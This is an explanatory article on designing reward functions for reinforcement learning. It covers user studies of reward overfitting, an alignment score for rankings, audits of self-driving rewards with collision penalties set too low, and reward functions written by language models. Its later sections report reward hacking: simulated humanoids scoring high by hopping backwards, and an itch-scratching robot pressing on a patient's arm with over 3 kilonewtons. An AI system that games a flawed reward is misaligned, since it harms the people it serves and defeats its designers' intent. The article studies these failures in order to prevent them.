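Some disagreement is unsurprising, because changing the discount factor changes the return and can change which policy is best. Changing the learning rate doesn't change which policy is best, yet the correlation between results at the two learning rates was only 0.11. Each result was an average over ten agents, so chance also lowered the correlations somewhat. But when the researchers retrained agents 1,000 times on the reward functions with the largest differences, those differences remained.

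The researchers then used four learning algorithms to test 107 of the participants' own reward functions that were valid in easy layouts. The rankings from different algorithms again had little in common. For PPO and A2C, the best reward function was the plain metric, [0, 0, 1, 1].

By the researchers' main measure, 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted their rewards. All 22 had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in easy layouts. The researchers counted someone as overfitting if, with at least one of three standard algorithms, a reward function they had tried and rejected led to over 20,000 more steps without hunger than their final one across 5,000 training runs.

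That definition is fairly easy to meet. The required difference is only four steps per run, and a final choice fails if any rejected one beats it by that much with any of the three algorithms, so some will fail by chance. When the researchers averaged performance across the algorithms instead, 46% of participants had overfitted. Some cases were extreme under either measure of a large difference. P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave about 28 steps without hunger per run with an algorithm called DDQN, but then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 0.2.

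Watching a trained agent is an unreliable way to check a reward function. The agent may behave well only because it hasn't discovered an unwanted policy that would earn more, or badly because it failed to learn from correct rewards. Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward function twice, once to specify the task and once to help a particular algorithm learn. Knox, a co-author of the study, gives similar advice and recommends plotting the two returns separately. If the return that includes shaping rewards rises while the task return falls, the agent is collecting shaping rewards at the expense of the task.

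One kind of shaping avoids this problem. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a value Φ(s), and the agent receives an extra reward for moving from state s to state s′:

extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is 1 when the agent isn't thirsty and 0 when it is. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains a point when it quenches its thirst and loses a point when it becomes thirsty again. These cancel out, so standing at the water earns nothing extra. The participants couldn't have used this method, because their four numbers rewarded being in a state, not moving between states.

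### Comparing whole runs

P25 could have found the mistake without training an agent, by comparing the total reward for a run in which the agent stays at the water with the total for the successful trip in the table above. Over 29 steps, staying earns about 5.3 and eating earns 2.65, although P25 obviously wanted the agent to eat. Knox calls looking for such mismatches the most powerful method he knows for finding errors in a reward function, and has used it to audit published rewards for self-driving cars.

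Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this check into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of what an agent did during a run. A person who knows the task ranks several trajectories from best to worst, and the computer ranks the same ones by return. The score then compares the two rankings pair by pair:

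σ = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only by return, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score is 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

In one example, a car's return is 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The comparison can also include a gamble, such as a policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked, but most people would rather leave the car parked than accept a one in ten chance of a crash. The three outcomes and the gamble make six pairs. Five are in the right order, and the pair of gambling and staying parked is reversed. With no ties,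 the score is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67.

Unlike watching a trained agent, this check doesn't depend on a learning algorithm. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the score, and potential-based shaping doesn't either if all the trajectories start in the same state.

### Eleven practitioners choosing between rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on Hungry Thirsty with 11 practitioners. Participants saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, and then repeatedly chose which of two reward functions fitted the expert's preferences better. Each person made four choices under each of three conditions:

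1. They saw only the two reward functions.
2. They also saw the coefficient for each one.
3. They saw the coefficients and a chart of where each ranking differed from the expert's.

In every condition, practitioners could go back to the expert's ranking and the clips. A choice counted as successful if agents trained on the selected rewards did better on the task metric.

| Information | Successful choices | Reported workload, from 1 to 7 |
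|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and chart | 95% | 1.83 |

Participants were also faster on average with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

The 65% is worse than it sounds because the two rewards in each pair usually produced very different results. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the better reward averaged between 30 and 52 steps without hunger, while those trained on the worse one averaged fewer than two. (The best possible policy averaged about 96 in the layout used for the ranking.) Yet about half of the participants did no better than chance when they were given only the reward values. In all 12 pairs, the better reward function gave the lower value for being hungry but not thirsty, so asking what the agent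 could earn by staying at the water would have given participants a good clue.

The coefficient clearly helped people choose, but the study tested it under easy conditions. The researchers generated the ranking from the task metric rather than asking a real expert, then judged the choices by the same metric, so the coefficient was a reliable guide to the right answer. A person's own ranking might contain mistakes, and making it takes time that the study didn't count. Participants also chose between finished reward functions instead of writing their own.

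Another limitation is that all 12 trajectories came from a single layout, with food and water in neighbouring corners. A reward function like P23's, which works when the food is close and fails when it is far away, could therefore get a high score despite containing the error that most of Booth and colleagues' participants made. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking trajectories that show very different behaviour. For a task like this one, designers should also rank such trajectories in the hardest layouts they can think of.

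### Tuning eight weights for a lander

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up study in which 11 practitioners tuned rewards for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. The reward function was a weighted sum of eight measurements, and participants chose the weights themselves. A domain expert, this time a real person and one of the researchers, had picked the better clip in each of 148 pairs. Participants saw 15 of these pairs.

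Five participants worked without the coefficient. Whenever they changed a weight, they saw the new return for both clips in each pair, so they could check every pair by hand. The other six saw the same returns and the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the group without it. The group with the coefficient also reported about 30% less workload.

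The difference in landings was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The mean and standard error for the group without the coefficient imply that one person wrote rewards that worked almost every time, while the other four wrote rewards that almost never did. If one more person in that group had succeeded, its average would have doubled. The result is still encouraging because both groups could see the same returns, and a single number summarizing those returns apparently made them easier to use.

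Tuning remained laborious. Participants changed the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it. The researchers therefore also had a computer learn the rewards from the expert's choices. Counting pairs doesn't tell the computer which small change to a weight would help, because the count stays the same until a pair switches order. Their method, Soft-TAC, replaces the count with a smooth score for each pair:

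y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh turns any difference into a number between −1 and 1, and α controls how quickly the result approaches those limits. The computer adjusts the weights to maximize the average score.

On Lunar Lander, agents trained on rewards learned this way from one person's choices landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual method of learning from preferences, but the difference was not statistically significant. Agents trained on the simulation's standard, hand-written reward landed there 100% of the time. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Soft-TAC produced faster laps than either the usual method or the existing rewards, but the preferences there came from lap times rather than a person's judgment.

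Other researchers have begun to use the coefficient. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses it to grade learned rewards for pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and highway driving.

### Whether a ranking can reveal an omission

In principle, comparing trajectories could also remind people of things they forgot. The parcel robot's designer may never think of flower beds while writing rewards, but would probably rank a run through one below a run around it. If the reward function has no term for flower beds, it gives two otherwise equal runs the same return, and the coefficient falls below 1. Changing the existing weights can't separate the two runs, so the designer can infer that something is missing. This would work only if one of the sampled runs went through a flower bed.

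Neither study tested this. The Hungry Thirsty ranking came from a known metric, and for Lunar Lander the researchers assumed the eight measurements were enough to describe the goal. Participants had to weigh those measurements but didn't have to think of new ones.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a procedure that starts earlier, drawing on Keeney's work on objectives:

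1. The designer lists every objective they can think of and asks why each one matters, until they reach the basic ones. "Avoid traffic", for example, becomes "minimize time".
2. They find something measurable for each basic objective, such as the length of the trip in seconds, and drop measurements that duplicate others.
3. They answer questions about which of two imaginary outcomes they would prefer, and the computer narrows down the weights that fit their answers.

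The last step would help someone like P25, because the designer considers the outcome of a whole run instead of the value of a single state. Designers are likely to leave things out in the first step if they list objectives as incompletely as the business students did. Asking why an objective matters may bring other objectives to mind, but Shi and Knox present the method and its mathematics without testing it on people.

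### How far one small grid can generalize

The 47% figure comes from 30 people, mostly students, who spent an hour on an unfamiliar task. A professional team would have more time and could test more layouts, but it would also usually face a much harder problem, with dozens of things to measure and no simple metric to copy. So the share of invalid reward functions in real projects could be higher or lower.

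Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one domain, but the habit of judging states one at a time probably extends beyond this grid. They cite earlier work in which people without technical training gave an agent feedback as it acted and also paid little attention to how rewards accumulate. They see the partly valid rewards as support for inverse reward design, a method that treats a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wants, not as a complete specification.

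## Published reward functions for self-driving cars

The participants in the grid-world study had a one-sentence goal and four numbers to choose. People who write reward functions for driving have no such goal, because there is no agreed measure of good driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined how researchers had dealt with this. It reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten of them in detail.

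They also had to write to authors for missing information. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time-step length and the conditions that end a run. A reader needs all four to work out which behaviour earns the most reward. The parcel robot, for example, had a reason to keep driving only because nothing ended its run.

### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first four in this table reveals a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

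| Check | What a failure looks like | Papers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints about how to drive | 13 of 19, and arguably two more |
| Order of preference | A clearly worse trip gets a higher return than a better one | 7 of 9 |
| Tolerance of risk | Driving beats staying parked even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | An agent has learned bad behaviour that the reward encourages | One mild case |
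| Missing attributes | The reward has no term for something that matters | Not counted |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Not counted |
| Trial and error | The designers tuned the reward until the agent behaved well | 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

The totals differ because collisions were impossible in one of the ten tasks and only eight groups of authors explained how they arrived at their rewards.

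The shaping check follows the textbook rule of rewarding the outcome you want rather than your idea of how to achieve it. One of the papers penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Another rewarded cars in a racing game for staying near the middle of the track. It reports that the cars then failed to take the best line, which is the mild loophole in the table. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping separated the hints from the actual goal.

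The rewards may have had no worse loopholes because the designers tuned them by trial and error, and would have seen any spectacular failure and changed the reward. But Booth and colleagues found that rewards tuned this way often work well only with the algorithm the designer used.

### What the rewards left out

Knox and colleagues list eight things a reward for driving should probably cover: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. They did not count how many papers lacked each one, but their descriptions of all ten reward functions show that none has a term for fuel, wear or pollution, and only two take account of traffic lights. One penalizes acceleration and another penalizes sharp steering, but none addresses passenger comfort more directly.

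Some of these gaps may be deliberate. A researcher who wants a simulated car to learn to turn left may leave out comfort because the simulation has no passengers. The gap becomes a problem when someone reuses the reward for a car that carries passengers.

Some attributes are also hard to measure. The obvious measure of progress, the share of the route covered, gives the same score to a car that always stops halfway and a car that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although the researchers would much rather commute in the second. They suggest expressing every attribute in money so that the terms can be added up. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of death would cost $11.60. The researchers have not built such a reward, and some items, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late, have no obvious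 price.

### The collision rate a reward accepts

Knox and colleagues compare three trips in their two checks on collisions. The car arrives safely in the first, drives well until it crashes halfway in the second, and never leaves its parking space in the third. They add up the rewards for each trip without discounting.

Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return than staying parked. (One of the seven is for the racing game, where a crash hurts nobody.) A system called CIRL gives the car points equal to its speed in km/h every tenth of a second. At 60 km/h the car collects 600 points per second, and hitting a pedestrian subtracts 100, as many as it collects in a sixth of a second. CIRL comes from the one paper that described its problem completely, so thorough documentation is not enough to prevent this mistake.

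The other two rewards rank the trips correctly, which makes it possible to calculate the crash rate at which driving and staying parked are worth the same. One is for crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision, and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres. A parked car runs out of time after 20 seconds. The returns are:

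- safe crossing: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- staying parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1

If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the two choices are equal when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 0.835. Under this reward, driving is better than staying parked as long as the car completes about five crossings for every crash. In distance, that is one collision every 0.11 km.

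The other reward breaks even at one collision every 1.02 km, which makes it the strictest of the nine. Knox and colleagues calculated a crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37, an estimate of the added risk from driving drunk. The reward's break-even point is still about 2,000 times that many crashes per kilometre.

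The comparison makes the intersection reward look a little worse than it is, because the car's whole route lies inside an intersection, one of the most dangerous places to drive. But a crash in one of every six attempts is unacceptable anywhere. One crash per 2,000 km, roughly the drunk teenager's rate, would be one crash per 100,000 crossings. Each safe crossing is worth 1.8 points more than staying parked, so to break even at that rate, the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

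A designer could make the car more reckless without changing the collision penalty, by lengthening the time limit. The same paper allows 60 seconds for crossings where something blocks the car's view. If everything else stays the same, staying parked then loses the car 3 points, and driving breaks even at fewer than two safe crossings per crash.

All nine reward functions give a safe trip a higher return than a crash, so the best policy for a car that can drive safely is to do so. The low crash penalties matter when safety is uncertain, as in thick fog, and the car has to decide whether to go at all.

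Designers also have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and if each crash subtracts 180,000 points, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the real penalty as part of the task, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it as the car improves.

### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

A few recent papers can't show how common each fault is now, but they do show that some habits have changed more than others.

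One change is a move away from shaping. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, studied an older reward that pays a car for driving at the desired speed. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so cars sometimes learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one. CaRL's reward is much simpler:

r_t = RC_t × (product of penalty factors) − T

RC_t is the percentage of the route the car completes in that time step. The penalty factors are below 1 while the car is breaking a lesser rule, such as the speed limit. A collision ends the run and subtracts a further T = 1 from the reward. Since the car can earn at most 100 points on a route, it can't keep collecting rewards by waiting.

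With small batches of training data, the older reward produced better drivers, scoring 34 out of 100 against CaRL's 21. With batches four times as large, CaRL scored 38 and the older reward only 2. A much longer training run raised CaRL's score to 64. More computing power can therefore remove some of the need for reward shaping.

CaRL's reward still fails the parking test, because a car that crashes halfway along its route gets 50 − 1 = 49 points and one that never moves gets none. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty small so that the agent would not learn to avoid driving. The reward discourages crashes mainly because a car that crashes misses out on the other 50 points.

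Other recent reward functions also set low penalties for collisions. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for arriving and subtracts 50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a coefficient of 2.0 for reaching the goal and either 0.5 or 3.0 for a collision. Leaving aside smaller terms, no collision penalty in these papers is more than one and a half times the reward for a successful trip. Some of these systems may also control risk outside the reward function, so these numbers alone don't determine how safely the cars drive.

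*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets the collision penalty high enough to outweigh every other objective. It also switches to a different reward when a passenger asks for a fast ride, a comfortable ride or an emergency stop, so the passenger can state a preference that the designer had no way of knowing.

Shaping is also still used. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalizes a car for straying from the centre of its lane. Most reward functions still leave out comfort. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists 13 papers with a speed penalty but only four with a penalty for jerk, the sudden changes in acceleration that passengers feel.

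### Stop signs in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, describe unusually clearly what happens when a reward lacks a term. They trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the system on a real vehicle. Many copies of the same agent learned by driving among each other, as in the earlier system Gigaflow. Unlike most of the papers in the 2021 audit, the paper lists every term and coefficient in its reward.

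The map uses the same kind of line for stop signs and yield signs. Yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so the researchers treated every such line as a yield sign and did not penalize cars for crossing it. They tested the cars in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator that counts missed stop signs, and the cars missed many of them.

The researchers watched recordings of 117 of these violations. In 62%, there was no other vehicle the car needed to react to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. The cars had apparently learned much of what a stop sign is for from the penalty for collisions, but they had not learned the rule itself.

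The red-light violations had a different cause. The reward penalized crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. In about 16% of the 110 violations the researchers inspected, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines running a red light differently. The penalty was encoded wrongly, as in the parcel robot example, so a checklist would not have caught the error.

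This reward would also do badly on the test for risk. In the version used for evaluation, the car loses 2 points for a collision at 36 km/h and earns 0.25 points for each waypoint, or about every 50 metres at that speed. Ignoring the smaller terms, the points it earns by driving cancel the penalties if it collides once every 0.4 km. Yet the Gigaflow paper, whose reward Sisask and colleagues used as a model for theirs, reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. The break-even rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a skilled agent will crash in situations it can handle. It shows how often an agent could crash and still score no worse than by standing still, if it had no safer way to make progress.

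### Why better optimization can make an omission worse

An agent that learns poorly may do little harm with an incomplete reward, because it never optimizes the reward well enough to sacrifice what the reward leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when a more thorough agent will make that sacrifice.

In one model, a person values L attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The written reward, or proxy, depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The agent keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

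The first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could lower a missing attribute a little further to gain more of something the proxy includes.

A small example, which is not from the paper, shows how the damage grows. Suppose a designer cares about a car's progress x and its passengers' comfort y, which can add up to at most 4. The designer's satisfaction is

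U = −2^(−x) − 2^(−y)

Under this formula, each further gain in progress matters less and each further loss of comfort matters more, but the written reward includes only progress.

| Progress (x) | Comfort (y) | Designer's satisfaction (U) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.06 |
| 6 | −2 | −4.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −16.00 |

At first the car has spare capacity, so it makes more progress without reducing comfort, and the designer is pleased. After that, every gain in progress reduces comfort. The written reward rises in every row. If an agent could get no further than the second row, the reward would seem fine, but a better agent trained on the same reward would end up in the last row.

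Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that satisfaction eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. First, the states that are possible and at least that satisfactory must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction leads to something impossible or unacceptable. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough. If comfort in the example can't go below 0, leaving it out leads at worst to a satisfaction of −1.06, which is still slightly better than the −1.25 at the start.

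The model's assumptions are harder to satisfy in real driving. Some attributes improve together. Gentle acceleration saves fuel and makes the ride more comfortable, so a reward for either fuel economy or comfort may protect the other. Physical limits also restrict how bad some attributes can get, since a car can brake only so hard, but collisions can still be very bad. The model also assumes that increasing a listed attribute always increases the proxy, but CaRL's reward stops at 100, so a car that can already finish its route without breaking any rules cannot increase its reward by sacrificing something else.

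The model also assumes the proxy never changes, whereas real designers revise their rewards. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision helps if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. At each point, the person should reward the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the example, that means rewarding progress until the car reaches the second row, then stopping. Another remedy is to make the agent leave every unlisted attribute as it is, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the agent would need to know what those attributes are, and the designer has not listed them.

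### Incomplete contracts

Economists study a similar problem in contracts, which can't state what should happen in every situation. Drafters overlook things, each extra clause takes time, and some terms are useless because no court could check whether anyone kept them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) finds that rewards are incomplete for parallel reasons, including limits on what engineers can get an agent to learn from. It concludes that researchers should expect a permanent gap between the reward and what people want, and design for it.

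The comparison is imperfect because a car that learns only from its reward has no other reason to brake gently. A taxi driver whose contract doesn't mention comfort will usually still do so, out of consideration for passengers or because they would complain. The two aids below are meant to supply some of what the car lacks, one by changing how the agent interprets the reward and the other by showing the designer more situations.

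### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants. This evidence is reliable only in the kinds of situations the designer had in mind.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot whose designer, Alice, wants it to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass and doesn't think of lava. If the robot later encounters lava and takes her reward literally, it will drive straight through.

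In inverse reward design, the robot considers many possible sets of weights w that Alice might really have wanted, and it judges each one by this formula:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) ÷ Z(w)

w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote. φ̃ describes what the robot does on her training map when it follows them, such as how many squares of grass it crosses, so w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were what she wanted. P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand, and β is how competent the robot takes Alice to be. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written. Dividing by it means the formula favours w only if her choice led to better behaviour than the alternatives would have.

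The training map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and the weight on lava doesn't affect the result. A reward that heavily penalizes lava is just as consistent with what Alice wrote as one that gives lava no weight.

The robot then has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose a square of dirt costs 1 point and the target is worth 20. One route crosses four squares of dirt and two of lava, and another goes around the lava on ten squares of dirt. The robot considers three values for lava (these numbers are also only an illustration):

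| Value of a lava square | Route through the lava | Route around it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4 | 10 |
| 0 | 16 | 10 |
| +5 | 26 | 10 |

The route through the lava scores higher on average, with 12.7 points against 10 for the route around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot compare the worst cases, which are −4 through the lava and 10 around it, so the robot goes around.

In the experiments, about 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. Robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and only raw sensor readings. The method worked less well when a program first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could mistake lava for the target. The researchers chose the written rewards themselves, so the experiments did not test rewards written by real designers.

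The method could also help with collision penalties that are too low. At an intersection where a car can always wait for a safe gap, a penalty of 10 and a penalty of 180,000 lead to the same behaviour. A car using the method could not rule out that the designer meant the larger penalty, so it should be more careful when a safe gap is no longer certain.

The method can make the robot too cautious. It avoids everything unfamiliar, including good surprises such as a large pot of gold, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it should eventually ask the designer about them. The method also relies on the written reward working well in training. Some participants in the grid-world study got even the easy layout wrong, and a robot that relied on their rewards would draw the wrong conclusions. A follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), states the assumption that the designer knows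 the true reward "implicitly". This assumption fits a requirement the designer forgot to write down, but not one that people form only when they see the results, as happened with some of the grading criteria.

### Showing designers where their reward may fail

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the same kind of inference to bring the designer back in:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in a few situations.
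2. The computer works out which other rewards would fit those situations about equally well.
3. It searches for a new situation that would best distinguish between them, using the expected information gain described earlier for clarifying questions.
4. The designer sees what the car does there and revises the reward.

They tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own university. In a simple simulation, a car had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six measurements, such as speed and distance from other cars. The experts revised their rewards over four rounds. The new situations were chosen by this method, at random, or for having the closest cars and cones.

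The researchers then tested the rewards in new situations and counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping. Rewards designed with the information-based method led to the fewest violations on average. The method also did better than the other two in simulations where a computer took the designer's place and the researchers knew the true reward.

Crowded roads were less useful than one might expect, probably because earlier versions of the reward already handled them. The information-based method often chose situations that looked easy, including a nearly empty road with only two other cars that led to a crash. In some of the situations that experts rated as the worst failures, the car narrowly missed another vehicle and so broke none of the seven rules. A program that counts violations would have passed these runs, but the experts saw at once that something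 was wrong. This resembles how the business students recognized objectives they had not listed, except that the experts were reacting to an event instead of an item on a list.

Designers may find it easier to write a reward for the new situation alone than one that works everywhere. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) found that designing a separate reward for each environment and letting the computer combine them is easier for designers and gives better results. He and Dragan's method can also work this way.

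The study involved few people and a very simple road, and the experts started with six measurements that somebody else had chosen. A designer can add another measurement after seeing a failure, and the computer then goes back over all the earlier rewards with the new measurement included. But the situations the method can show depend on the simulator. This one varied the positions of cars and cones, which could remind a designer about tailgating but not about stop signs.

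## Reward functions written by language models

The experts in He and Dragan's study still wrote their own rewards, and the computer only picked the test situations. A language model can write the rewards too, turning a one-sentence task description into dozens of reward functions. A computer can then train an agent on each, which automates the trial and error that most practitioners do by hand. This removes an omission only if the model includes the missing requirement or a later step exposes the gap.

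### From a sentence to a trained robot

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern that most later systems follow:

1. GPT-4 reads a task description and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward function, and writes 16 reward functions as short programs.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each one.
3. The computer scores each policy on a task metric that comes with the benchmark, such as whether a pair of robot hands completed the task.
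4. The system keeps the best reward function and gives GPT-4 a summary of how each of its terms changed during training.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions. The search runs for five rounds.

Eureka's reward functions matched or beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. When Eureka started from an expert's reward function, it also improved on it, whether the original was good or poor. Ma, Liang and colleagues suggest that people generally know which measurements matter but are less skilled at building a reward from them. That fits the grid-world study, where participants knew the goal but chose the wrong numbers. Eureka is therefore a promising way to help people avoid encoding their goals wrongly.

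It helps less with omissions, because a requirement missing from the metric has no effect on which reward function step 4 keeps. The paper acknowledges that the metric may not fully match what people want. In one test, a person's written comments guided revisions to the reward function for a running humanoid. Twenty people compared the result with the humanoid from the ordinary loop, and a large majority preferred the one trained with comments, which ran a little slower but had a steadier gait.

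### Six methods and thirty design choices

Researchers have since proposed many variations on this loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from a team at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six methods on 21 simulated tasks. The tasks come from four benchmarks: MuJoCo (simple moving bodies), Meta-World (a robot arm handling objects), Assistax (a robot helping a patient) and HumanoidBench (a humanoid walking and crawling). Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward function, and five of the six methods trained 40 policies per search.

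*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) keeps several groups of reward functions and combines promising ones, instead of revising only the best one. RDA, from *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), replaces the task metric with a model that evaluates images of the robot. REvolve did best on every benchmark except HumanoidBench, where RDA did best. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest.

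Later rounds helped less and less, probably because the model mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. Adjusting weights can't add a missing term, as in the example of the parcel robot and the flower bed.

The researchers also tested 30 design choices by adding them to existing methods on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of a policy that earned the highest return under its own reward during training
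- summarizing the feedback for the model that writes the rewards
- scoring candidates by task success
- giving that model the last four turns of its earlier work

They then modified RDA, trying 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. The resulting recipe, ERA-U, makes five simple changes, including the first of the four choices above. A second recipe, ERA-S, is the same except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward instead of a model's judgment. ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, even when the tasks used in development were excluded. The researchers present the recipes as evidence that a small search over simple choices can improve results considerably, and they expect further search to find better recipes.

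### High scores for hopping backwards

These rankings all rest on benchmark scores. To check what the scores meant, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced them. They rated completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task the way they expected). The rank correlation between their ratings was 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, where 1 means they ranked the clips in the same order.

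Those figures come from only 24 and 17 clips that both people rated, and both raters knew the purpose of the study. Part of the disagreement over naturalness may come from individual raters' inconsistency. When a rater unknowingly saw a clip twice, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.91 for completion but 0.71 for naturalness.

The humanoids were easier to judge. Of 73 naturalness ratings, 70 were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in all 73. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, the reward function supplied with the benchmark task, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A high score therefore didn't guarantee normal walking. But nearly all the low-scoring humanoids looked unnatural too, so the ratings don't show that pursuing a higher score made the movement stranger.

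The problem is in the reward, rather than in any tendency of reinforcement learning to find odd solutions. To check this, the researchers wrote two movement routines by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. These routines earned about as much reference reward as the nine learned policies.

Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the scoring rules are flawed from those where an agent exploits a bug or missing constraint in the simulator, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. The backwards hop is mainly a case of flawed scoring rules, and the remedy is to change them.

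In a more alarming case from Assistax, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch earned a high reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons. That is roughly the weight of 300 kg, enough to cause severe pain.

Most successful policies were less strange. Of the 75 clips with high completion ratings, 11 had low naturalness ratings. On Meta-World, where the arm mostly pushes, opens and closes things, naturalness ratings also correlated fairly well with the benchmark score.

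### Whose text was incomplete

People describing a task usually say what a robot should achieve and little about how. Anyone who asks a robot to scratch an itch would agree at once that it must not injure them. Leaving this out is like the traveller not mentioning that they object to a very long layover. Other expectations, about how natural the robot's movements should be, are closer to taste. Two people may reasonably disagree about how a robot arm should move towards a button, and neither may care much.

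HumanoidBench's reward for walking also leaves something out. It combines upright posture, forward speed and low effort, but the backwards hop shows that it doesn't require a normal gait. Although the model writing the rewards was never given this reference reward, most of the methods used it to choose among the model's candidates on these tasks, so the omission could still affect the result.

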